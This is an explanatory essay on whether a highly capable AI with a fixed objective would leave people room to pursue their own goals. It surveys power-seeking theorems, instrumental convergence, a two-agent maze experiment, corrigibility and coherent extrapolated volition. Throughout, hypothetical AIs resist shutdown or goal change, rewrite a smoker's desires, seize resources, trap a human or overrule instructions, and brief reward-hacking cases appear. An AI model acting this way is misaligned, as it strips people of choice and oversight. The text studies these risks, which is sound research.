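# Can a highly capable AI with a fixed objective leave other agents room to pursue their own goals?

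## What the question asks

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to reach a goal. AI safety researchers have long asked what happens to everyone else when such an agent becomes far more capable than people and its goal stays the same whatever they want. One answer is that the agent will come to control any decision that affects its goal, because someone else's decision might work against that goal. Others think this depends on the goal or on how developers build the agent, and have proposed designs that would leave people in charge of their own lives. The dispute draws on decision theory, the study of rational choice, and on political philosophy, where people debated life under a stronger party long before computers existed.

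Suppose a town council gives an AI a single goal, to maximise the residents' health. Some residents smoke, some climb mountains, and a few refuse treatment that their doctors recommend. They know the risks and want to carry on. While the AI is weak, it can print leaflets, send reminders and forecast avalanches, and the residents' choices stay theirs because the AI has no means of changing them. If it gains control of the shops and roads, it can stop the tobacco deliveries and close the track to the mountain. If it gains a detailed model of each resident's mind, it can find the remark, or the new friend, that makes a smoker stop wanting to smoke. The AI never malfunctions and its goal stays the same throughout, but it gains more ways to pursue that goal.

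In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the town's arrangement the "standard model" of AI, in which people supply a fixed, known objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Within that model, power means being able to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". By this definition, the more powerful the town's AI is, the less its results depend on what the residents want.

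### Utility and maximisers

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each outcome. Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, writes it as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the available action with the highest expected utility.

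In an example with invented figures, one smoker in the town can expect 40 more healthy years if they quit and 30 if they don't. The AI's utility is the number of healthy years.

| What the AI does | Chance that the smoker quits | Expected healthy years |
|---|---|---|
| Prints warnings | 20% | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 32 |
| Stops tobacco deliveries | 90% | 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 39 |
| Works on the smoker's wish to smoke | 99% | 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 30 = 39.9 |

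A maximiser prints warnings if that is all it can do. Once it can stop the deliveries, it stops them, and once it can change the smoker's wish to smoke, it does that instead. Its calculation uses the smoker's preference only to predict what will happen, since that preference is why a warning fails 80% of the time.

The formula alone doesn't imply any of this, because the council could have told the AI to subtract something for overriding the smoker. If the deduction were 7.5 years, an AI that controlled only the shops would go back to printing warnings, since 39 minus 7.5 is less than 32. The same deduction wouldn't stop an AI that could act directly on the smoker's mind, because 39.9 minus 7.5 is 32.4, which is more than 32. So a penalty that protects somebody from a weaker system may not protect them from a stronger one with the same objective.

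The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Briggs gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry but encumbered scores 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10, taking the umbrella has an expected score of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4. So a council that has only ranked the outcomes for its AI has not yet settled what the AI will do.

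The phrase "has a utility function" can also mean different things. The forum post *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design* distinguishes between the goals an agent represents internally and plans with, the goals an observer might infer from its behaviour, and the goals it would settle on after reflection. The town AI represents its objective internally and plans with it. The inferred sense is much weaker because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, any history of behaviour fits some utility function.

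### What the objective scores

An outcome-based objective scores only the resulting state of the world, while a history-based objective scores the whole course of events, including the AI's own acts. If the council's instruction amounts to "have the healthiest possible population in forty years' time", it is outcome-based, and the score is the same whether the residents chose to give up tobacco or had it taken away.

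Plenty of ordinary goals are history-based. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world at a single moment shows whether the author succeeded, because the records might have vanished or somebody might have forged them. Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules care about histories in this way too. (Ngo later doubted that the essay's formal definitions were useful, while standing by its broad thrust. The book example does not depend on them.)

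For the town, the difference matters most when control is worth protecting. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes observes that "the humans will remain in control" can't be reduced to a ranking of future states. An AI that cared only about humans being in control at the end could take control away now and return it much later. If the town AI's objective covered only whether climbers were free at the end, it could confine them all for thirty years, release them in excellent health, and still fully meet that objective.

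An AI with a fixed objective does not revise that objective in response to other agents' wishes. If the residents petition it, the AI may use the petition to predict their behavior, but its goal is still health. Capability does not obviously guarantee that an objective stays fixed. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, suggest that an advanced AI might have reason to alter its own utility function to bargain better or resist blackmail. Russell's own alternative, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is a machine that must pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. This is harder to classify, because the machine's top-level aim stays fixed while its idea of what to do changes as people show it what they want. It would treat a refused operation as evidence about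 the goal.

An objective is single when it trades everything off on one scale. The deduction of 7.5 years put the smoker's freedom on such a scale by measuring its value in healthy years. Briggs notes that assigning utilities forces comparisons that may have no good answer, such as whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's. Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that utility functions run into practical and conceptual trouble when a system must pursue several independent objectives that do not reduce to one another. A fixed objective need not be single. The council could give its AI a permanent list of separate standards, on waiting times, clean water and consent, with no rule for trading one off against another.

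Finally, an objective may cover every place, period and person, or it may be limited. The council could have set a limited one, such as running a clinic that treats whoever walks in, on a set budget, until Friday. Ngo mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of services of roughly this kind, each with limits on its time and resources. The limits have to apply to the AI's actions as well as to the outcomes it scores. An AI that scores only lung health in one town might still buy up tobacco farms abroad, because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different final goals to favour the same means.

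Arguments about AI risk often assume all of these properties together. The forum post *AI agents have contextual utility functions* objects that the usual case for catastrophe assumes a utility function that is both "single and constant". An argument that depends on the objective being single and unlimited in scope does not establish anything about objectives that are only fixed.

### What leaving room can mean

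On the plainest reading, an AI leaves the residents room if their options stay open. For example, tobacco is on sale, the track is passable, and the patient can walk out of the hospital. "Room", used on its own, means the range of goals an agent could still reach through its own choices, given what the AI does.

An AI can leave a person's options open, though, and still do a good deal of steering. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a very powerful AI that wants a person to have at least a million dollars. It forecasts that the person will earn $999,750 unaided, so it gives them $250. By one reckoning the person earned 99.975% of the money, but by another their effort made no difference, because the AI would have made up any shortfall it foresaw. If the AI instead gave a flat million as a general policy and let the person earn the $999,750 on top, it would give four thousand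 times as much help but decide less of the outcome, because every dollar the person earned would add to the total.

Yudkowsky's example brings out a demand that the agent's own choices decide what happens. *Capability and Freedom* (2001), the philosopher Philip Pettit's defence of the economist Amartya Sen, makes that demand more exact. It requires that people get what they prefer because they prefer it, and that they would have got the alternative if they had preferred that. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The AI that removes the smoker's craving fails the same test, although every resident it has treated is satisfied. The test does not require anybody to actually make a choice. In Sen's example, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because the patient would have refused it, even though they think this lowers the chance of recovery.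 Sen counts that as respecting the patient's liberty, and the town's refusers would presumably agree.

This kind of room is hard to write into an objective because it depends on what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, which even a complete record of events leaves out. A commenter on Byrnes's post made this point about off-switches. People want the AI to stop if they try to stop it, but an AI that scores well whenever presses and stoppages coincide has a reason to manipulate who presses the switch. Here, "autonomy" means that an agent actually steers its own life, which requires room and may require more.

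On a stricter reading, other agents have room only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. They have options, and their day-to-day choices take effect, but only while the master's mood lasts. Political philosophers call this condition domination. A town AI that could close the mountain track tomorrow but happens not to is in a similar position towards the climbers. Freedom from domination does not guarantee options or choices that take effect. The same entry describes a community that regulates life in minute detail under known and non-arbitrary rules, where nobody has a master but there is hardly anything left to choose.

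The agents who need room may be humans, animals or other AIs. Adam Bales writes in *Against Willing Servitude* that humans and many animals matter morally for their own sake, and that AIs may one day do so too. If they do, he holds, shaping an AI's desires to make it a willing servant would impair its autonomy. The town AI does something close to this when it deals with the smoker. No design can give everyone all the room they might like, since one resident's smoke drifts into another's kitchen. The realistic question is how much room each agent keeps and who settles the conflicts.

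### How strong the claim is

People who say that a maximiser leaves others no say may be making a strong claim or a much weaker one. Taken literally, they are claiming that every maximiser overrides other agents. The forum post *Why FAI will not be an expected utility maximizer* (FAI stands for "friendly AI") comes close to this claim. It says that a superintelligent maximiser will put the world into its preferred configuration, and that "No human has any say in what will happen." A footnote makes an exception for a utility function that includes an emulated human brain whose job is to choose the AI's utility function. A simpler exception is an AI whose utility function gives 1 to histories in which it leaves the residents alone and 0 to all others. This AI is a maximiser, and it leaves the residents alone. One such case disproves a claim about every maximiser, but it doesn't show that anyone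 could build a useful AI this way.

A weaker claim is that most maximisers override others. The same post includes a version of this claim, that nearly all utility functions reach their maximum in worlds far from the present one. There are infinitely many utility functions, so "most" depends on how they are counted, and a different way of counting might produce a different majority. Even a secure result of this kind would be of limited use to the council, since councils do not choose objectives at random.

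The claim that matters most in practice is about the maximisers people are likely to build. Whether it is true depends on what developers ask for, how well they specify it, and what training produces. Russell, for example, expects people to state their objectives incompletely, and concludes that the standard model makes a loss of control "almost inevitable". Someone could accept this and still agree that a harmless maximiser is possible in principle.

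### Five views

One view is that maximising itself is the problem, because a sufficiently powerful maximiser will override other agents wherever their choices could lower its score. A more hopeful view is that the AI can still maximise if other agents' autonomy is part of what it maximises. Yudkowsky, for example, holds that an AI must respect a person's desire not to be "optimized too hard". Others would limit the AI's effects, for instance with an impact measure, which penalises the AI for moving the world, or the outcomes others can reach in it, too far from some baseline. Supporters of corrigibility want an AI that lets its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down and keeps them able to do so. To make agents accept shutdown, Thornley (2025) proposes training them to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. The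 last view replaces the single objective with rights or boundaries that protect what is properly an agent's own to decide, and the AI may not violate them even to make a town healthier.

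## The case that a maximiser overrides other agents

### Why other people matter to the score

The argument that the town's AI would override the residents, even though it has nothing against them, comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Russell. It rests on two claims that Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, combines as the "Omohundro-Bostrom theory". The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The second, instrumental convergence, is that certain means are useful for most final goals, including staying switched on, becoming more capable, gathering resources and keeping the same goal.

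A resident's choices affect the AI's score much as the weather does, except that the AI may one day be able to control them. If it can, it will change any choice that lowers the score, as with the smoker, unless doing so would lower the score further.

People also hold resources, including their own bodies. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible (quoted in Thorstad, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). Within hours the system has read the medical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Bostrom thinks that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, and people are made of them. Yudkowsky writes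 that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else" (quoted in Gallow, *Instrumental Divergence*).

Finally, people can interfere by switching the AI off or trying to change its goal. As Russell points out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Häggström describes an AI that maximises paperclips and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips. Switching goals would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal and has a reason to stop anybody who might change it. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the paperclip maximiser changes its goal and to destroy them if it refuses.

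Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this part of the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a maximiser could let its overseers change its goals without being irrational, but it would still have a reason to control the smoker.

A maximiser would not necessarily attack people at the first opportunity. A weak one has the same reasons to seek control as a strong one, but it asks, trades and obeys because it would lose a fight. On this argument, its behaviour would change once it could override people with little effort or risk. If that is right, years of good behaviour from a weak system are weak evidence of how a stronger system with the same objective would behave.

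### What the objective leaves out

Russell also argues more generally that an objective usually includes only a few of the world's variables, and that a machine optimising it will often push the others to extreme values. The machine will give up any amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. An AI scored only on residents' health would close every pub in town for good if that added one healthy day to one resident's life.

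Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only $J < L$ of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing indefinitely. The robot keeps raising its score on the objective it was given and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest feasible score.

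Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The designers' utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose, using invented figures, that revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, and it raises them together. Because the squares already add up to 100, diversity and well-being have to fall. The total first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5, but the system keeps raising revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being end at 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than the 16 it started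 with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could do better by lowering it slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, so it wouldn't have settled.

Their main theorem is that, whichever incomplete objective the person chooses, the robot will eventually reduce the person's utility to any given level, however low, if some attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. This result holds exactly when, loosely speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. One way to meet this condition is for each additional unit of an attribute to add less utility, relative to the resources it requires, than the one before.

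How far the theorem applies to the residents depends on its assumptions. In the model, everything people value uses up some of the shared resources, so the robot always gains by cutting whatever its objective leaves out. A freedom that took no resources from the AI would be safe from this kind of cut. Many freedoms may be like that if the AI has a modest goal, but very few would be if it could use all the land and energy there is. The theorem also covers only incomplete objectives, so it doesn't show that a maximiser with a complete one would do harm. Finally, it assumes that the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can keep gaining by updating it, if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too fast for the person to react.

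### Dividing up resources

An AI may leave other people with nothing if its objective omits them, but including them doesn't settle how much they get. Suppose an AI controls $R$ units of a resource, keeps $x$ for its own projects and leaves $R - x$ to everyone else. The table gives the result for four objectives, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly.

| The AI maximises | Left to others if R = 100 | Left to others if R = 1,000,000 |
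|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x + 5\ln(R-x)$ | 5 (5%) | 5 (0.0005%) |
| $\ln x + 0.25\ln(R-x)$ | 20 (20%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| $\ln x + 0.01(R-x)$ | 0 | 999,900 (99.99%) |

Suppose an AI divides $R$ units of resources between itself and other people, and keeps $x$ of them. If its objective is $x$ alone, it keeps everything. If its objective is $x + 5\ln(R-x)$, another unit for itself is always worth 1, while another unit for other people is worth $5/(R-x)$. That falls below 1 once they have more than 5 units, so the AI gives them 5 and keeps the rest, however large $R$ is.

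With $\ln x + 0.25\ln(R-x)$, the AI's own units also lose value as it collects more of them. The two sides balance when

$$\frac{1}{x} = \frac{0.25}{R-x}$$

which means that others have a quarter as much as the AI, or 20% of the total. Under the last objective, the AI's own needs fade while each unit for others stays worth 0.01. It keeps the first 100 units and gives away everything after that.

So greater capability can shrink other people's share, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on the shape of the objective. The second objective is the easiest to misjudge. An AI with only 4 units would leave all of them to other people, and one with 10 would leave half, so anyone who tested it at that stage would think it generous. With the same objective and a million units, it would leave other people a share close to nothing.

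Whether 5 units would be a disaster depends on whether people can live on that amount. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily wipe out its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other countries, and that an AI might do the same. In the table, even a modest weight on other people's resources leaves them something, provided the first few units count for a lot. But the units measure only what people hold, and an AI could leave them a fifth of everything while still controlling how they spend it.

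### The power-seeking theorems

Nobody knows what shape the objectives of future AIs will have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, therefore looked for behaviour that would be best under most objectives. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward for each one it visits. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. They define the agent's power in state $s$ as

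$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\big[V^*_r(s,\gamma) - r(s)\big]$$

where $r$ is a reward function drawn from a range of possible ones, $D$, and $V^*_r(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect from $s$ onwards. They subtract $r(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer do anything about it. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Power in this sense is an average ability to achieve goals, taken over many goals the agent might have.

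For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, because it can only get the off state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

The theorems work by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four places, one of which is being switched off, and the places carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off carries the reward of 4 in only 6 of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. The particular numbers don't matter, because whenever a set of rewards makes shutdown the best place to be, swapping its reward with that of another place makes that other place the best.

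Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose two choices lead to separate parts of the environment, and the possibilities after one include a copy of the possibilities after the other. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the choice with more possibilities as favour the other. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened this result. In a toy case with four places where the agent could end up, they raised the share of rearrangements favouring the choice with more possibilities from at least half to at least three quarters. In the video game Pac-Man, which has thousands of ways to carry on, they suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately. They also extended the results beyond perfectly optimal agents to many "retargetable" ones, whose behaviour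 someone can redirect by changing a setting such as the goal.

All of these theorems are about the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the best policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. (Turner's attainable-utility penalties, which penalise an AI for changing how well it could pursue other goals, grew out of similar ideas.) In the town example, the theorems imply that the AI would have a reason to avoid the off-switch under most goals, but they don't show that it would close the mountain track.

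### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied what happens when a second agent is present. They put a "human" and an "AI" in a simulated maze with 31 cells. Before the AI was trained, the human learned the best behaviour for each of many random goals. Harris and Suo then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it, with random goals statistically unrelated to the human's. They froze it because they reasoned that a powerful AI would learn so fast that people's behaviour would seem fixed by comparison.

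They then used a two-agent version of Turner's measure to calculate each agent's power for every arrangement of the two in the maze. There were 961 arrangements when the agents could share a cell and 930 when they couldn't. In all four versions of the experiment, the correlation between the AI's power and the human's was negative, so positions that gave the AI more power tended to give the human less.

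| How far ahead the agents look | They can share a cell | They block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

In one comparison, the short-sighted human's power fell from 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor to 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it had more ways to go, even though neither agent had the goal of beating the other. On an earlier 3 × 3 grid, the correlation between the two agents' power was about −0.5, and it reached zero only when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

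Blocking eased the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so preferred to keep apart. But the far-sighted AI came to value being able to trap the human, even though it had no interest in trapping anybody. Its power was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to seal the exit. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly, somewhere above a discount rate of 0.9.

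The agents can pass through each other but still compete, because Harris and Suo gave each one a random reward for every joint arrangement, so nearly every simulated human cared where the AI was standing. A human who only wanted to reach a particular cell would not have cared. The frozen human also couldn't learn to stay out of the corridor, as a real person presumably would. The exact correlations are therefore a poor guide to how an AI would affect real people, but the dead end clearly shows that one agent can gain options by reducing another's, even when their goals are unrelated.

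### Would it really seek power?

The philosophical critics accept that power is useful but question whether an AI would therefore seek it. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with many goals, yet most people never try to become one because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

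Gallow then supposes that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In any one-off decision, the AI is equally likely to prefer either of two options, whatever they are. If there are three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen. Gallow does find that the AI will lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and, when decisions come in sequence, towards acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and argues that having more choices later isn't the same as having power in the ordinary sense.

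Some people reply that seeking power will have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about its desires. That is fair for drawbacks such as delay, but Gallow also counts the chance of failure against seeking power, and that chance can fall as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants. The town's AI, for example, had the same objective when it could only print leaflets, but an attempt to take power then would have been more likely to fail.

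Thorstad argues that to support a prediction of catastrophe, one must show that many kinds of agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that they would tend to seek it. For example, Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values things like fairness and other people's welfare. An AI with several values of this kind might also stop well short of taking over.

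One of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. It starts with the model in which most goals favour staying on because there are more places to go, then replaces the single "off" state with a huge, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. Dreamland has more possibilities than the outside world, so by the same theorem most goals favour going in. If the theorem is a good guide to real agents, engineers could make AIs safe by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support too.

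The town's AI would certainly stay out of Dreamland, because counting sheep does not improve anyone's health. But that prediction relies on knowing the AI's goal, so it abandons the attempt to predict behaviour from the number of possible goals alone. Thorstad makes the same point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes would make Thorstad a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most rearrangements of the values favour crime. Neither fact makes Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

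The remaining question is what goals training produces. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded when few tomato plants looked dry. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cancer cure, it refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the request better than Russell's imaginary system did, but weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had the means to act. If GPT-4o does weigh a cure against other values, it is not pursuing the fixed instruction to cure cancer regardless of the harm, so its refusal doesn't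 show that an AI maximising that instruction would be safe.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. Tarsney treats power as the range of probabilities an agent could bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to take a path that keeps every possibility another path offers and adds more. If the path extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly take it, even at a small risk. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but doubts the coherence theorems that some people use to argue that any capable agent must.

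Real choices, however, usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should take the first path, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that cares about just one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Nobody can say which path an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

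This uncertainty fades as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it wants. Nearly every maximiser would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. Tarsney thinks the prediction would be much weaker in a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents have rivals.

One agent's power need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will each accept anything the others suggest, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But if they want different pizzas and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Joe Carlsmith's liberal reply to the argument is roughly that people with conflicting tastes manage to share a town. However, those people are usually much closer to each other in strength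 than a resident would be to an unstoppable AI.

The critics have the stronger argument about random goals, because neither counting goals nor counting options shows that most possible AIs would take over. Their objections are much less reassuring for a town that has already given its AI an open-ended goal and the means to pursue it. The smoker's choice lowers that AI's score, which gives the AI a reason to change it, whatever AIs with other goals would do.

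### A benevolent maximiser

Even an AI that maximised everyone's welfare, rather than some narrow or foolish goal, would compare people's use of their resources with the best use it could make of them. If the fuel in a resident's boat would do more good in an ambulance, then by its own objective the AI should take the fuel. The resident's ownership of the boat would count only so far as taking the fuel caused distress or disrupted useful habits.

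Diminishing returns offer some protection. A poor person usually gains more from an extra unit than a rich one, so a welfare maximiser would try not to let anyone starve. But this protection can disappear if the AI is able to create new people, or other beings whose welfare counts. Suppose that a person with $r$ units has a welfare of $\ln r$, and that the AI has a million units for a town of 100 residents. If it can't add anyone, it gives each resident 10,000 units, for a total welfare of about 921. If it can add people at no extra cost, it maximises

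$$n \ln\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of people. The best result is about 368,000 people with roughly 2.7 units each, and the total is about 368,000. The original residents now have 0.027% of the resources between them. The AI would score just as well if none of them were there, provided that it replaced them with people who were equally well off.

The council could prevent this by counting only the welfare of existing residents. The resources would then go to those residents, but the maximiser would still decide how to use them. *Why FAI will not be an expected utility maximizer* describes a fictional community whose members live happily while somebody secretly manipulates them. A welfare maximiser's objective would not rule out running the town this way if it made the residents happier.

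As long as the AI is a poor judge of what makes people happy, it has a good reason to let them choose for themselves, because they usually know more about their own lives. That reason weakens as the AI's predictions improve. Once the AI can predict better than a person which job, friend or hobby would suit them, letting them decide will often lead to a worse result, unless the objective counts choosing for oneself as part of welfare.

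## The case for writing autonomy into the objective

Some people worry that a benevolent AI would run people's lives for them. Defenders of maximising reply that a correct objective would count making one's own choices as a good. Most people want to choose their own work, friends and risks, and many would give up some comfort or health to keep doing so. If people value making these choices, an objective that omits this value is incomplete, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted values applies. Defenders would therefore add the value to the objective and let the AI maximise.

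In the smoker's case this could work. The council's deduction of 7.5 years was slightly too small to stop an AI that could act on the smoker's mind. Warnings produced an expected 32 healthy years and a certain quitter could expect 40, so no intervention could have gained more than 8 years over the warnings. Any deduction above 8 years would therefore have protected the smoker from an AI of any ability. But the same deduction could become too small if quitting offered more years. If better medicine let a quitter expect 100 healthy years, warnings would yield 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44, and the deduction would have to exceed 56.

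People also disagree about how much autonomy should weigh. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly argues that people reason badly and that autonomy isn't valuable enough to make up for what they lose as a result. An AI that weighed autonomy this way would probably still take the tobacco away, even though its objective included autonomy.

The council would also have to say what it means to respect autonomy. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we respect people's autonomy, and avoid paternalism, when we help them achieve their aims. Groll (2012) quotes this in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* and denies that it is always true. An AI might supply the smoker with cigarettes only because contented patients turn up for their check-ups. The smoker would get what they wanted, but the AI would not have treated their wish as a reason in itself. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, adds that what a person chooses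 may differ from what they prefer, and both may differ from what they would prefer without their false beliefs. Grill would respect both choices and preferences, giving some priority to informed and coherent preferences. An AI that followed this advice would need to know what people would prefer if they were better informed.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an AI that works out the "volition" of humanity as a whole. The essay illustrates this with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Giving him box A without telling him where the diamond is would not help him much.

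Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to much harder questions. Yudkowsky describes it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had developed together. The AI predicts what people would want after these changes and acts on the wishes they would share. The AI's guiding question stays the same, but the answer depends on the people it studies.

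Yudkowsky names three things that weaken the case for acting on such a prediction: spread (the prediction is uncertain), muddle (the person's wishes contradict each other) and distance (the AI would find it hard to explain the result to the person as they are now). Where humanity's future decisions are unsettled, the AI leaves the options open and waits. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, nearly everyone wants protection from a paperclip maximiser, but people disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would stop the maximiser and leave the toppings alone. In the town, it might guarantee clean water and let the residents decide whether to climb.

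Yudkowsky also sets a higher standard for steering people into a particular future than for keeping them out of one. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to press cheesecake on people today, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This difference means that people are less protected from bans than from compulsion. A ban on tobacco would still need wide agreement among people's extrapolated wishes, though less than compulsory mountaineering would.

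Suppose Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky thinks other people should then accept Fred's decision, because humans extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. He does not extend this rule to a vastly capable AI. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting him. So CEV permits an AI to overrule Fred's clear instruction based on what a hypothetical version of him would want.

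A defender can answer that the AI must extrapolate Fred's wish not to be overruled along with his other wishes, and will respect it if it would survive more knowledge and reflection. But the AI judges whether the wish would survive, and the further the AI extrapolates, the less Fred can check. At what Yudkowsky calls long distance, Fred would by definition find the result incomprehensible. The AI could instead treat its extrapolation as advice and act on it only once Fred accepts it. That would help protect Fred from a clumsy AI, but an AI that could predict his response to every argument could also choose the arguments that would persuade him.

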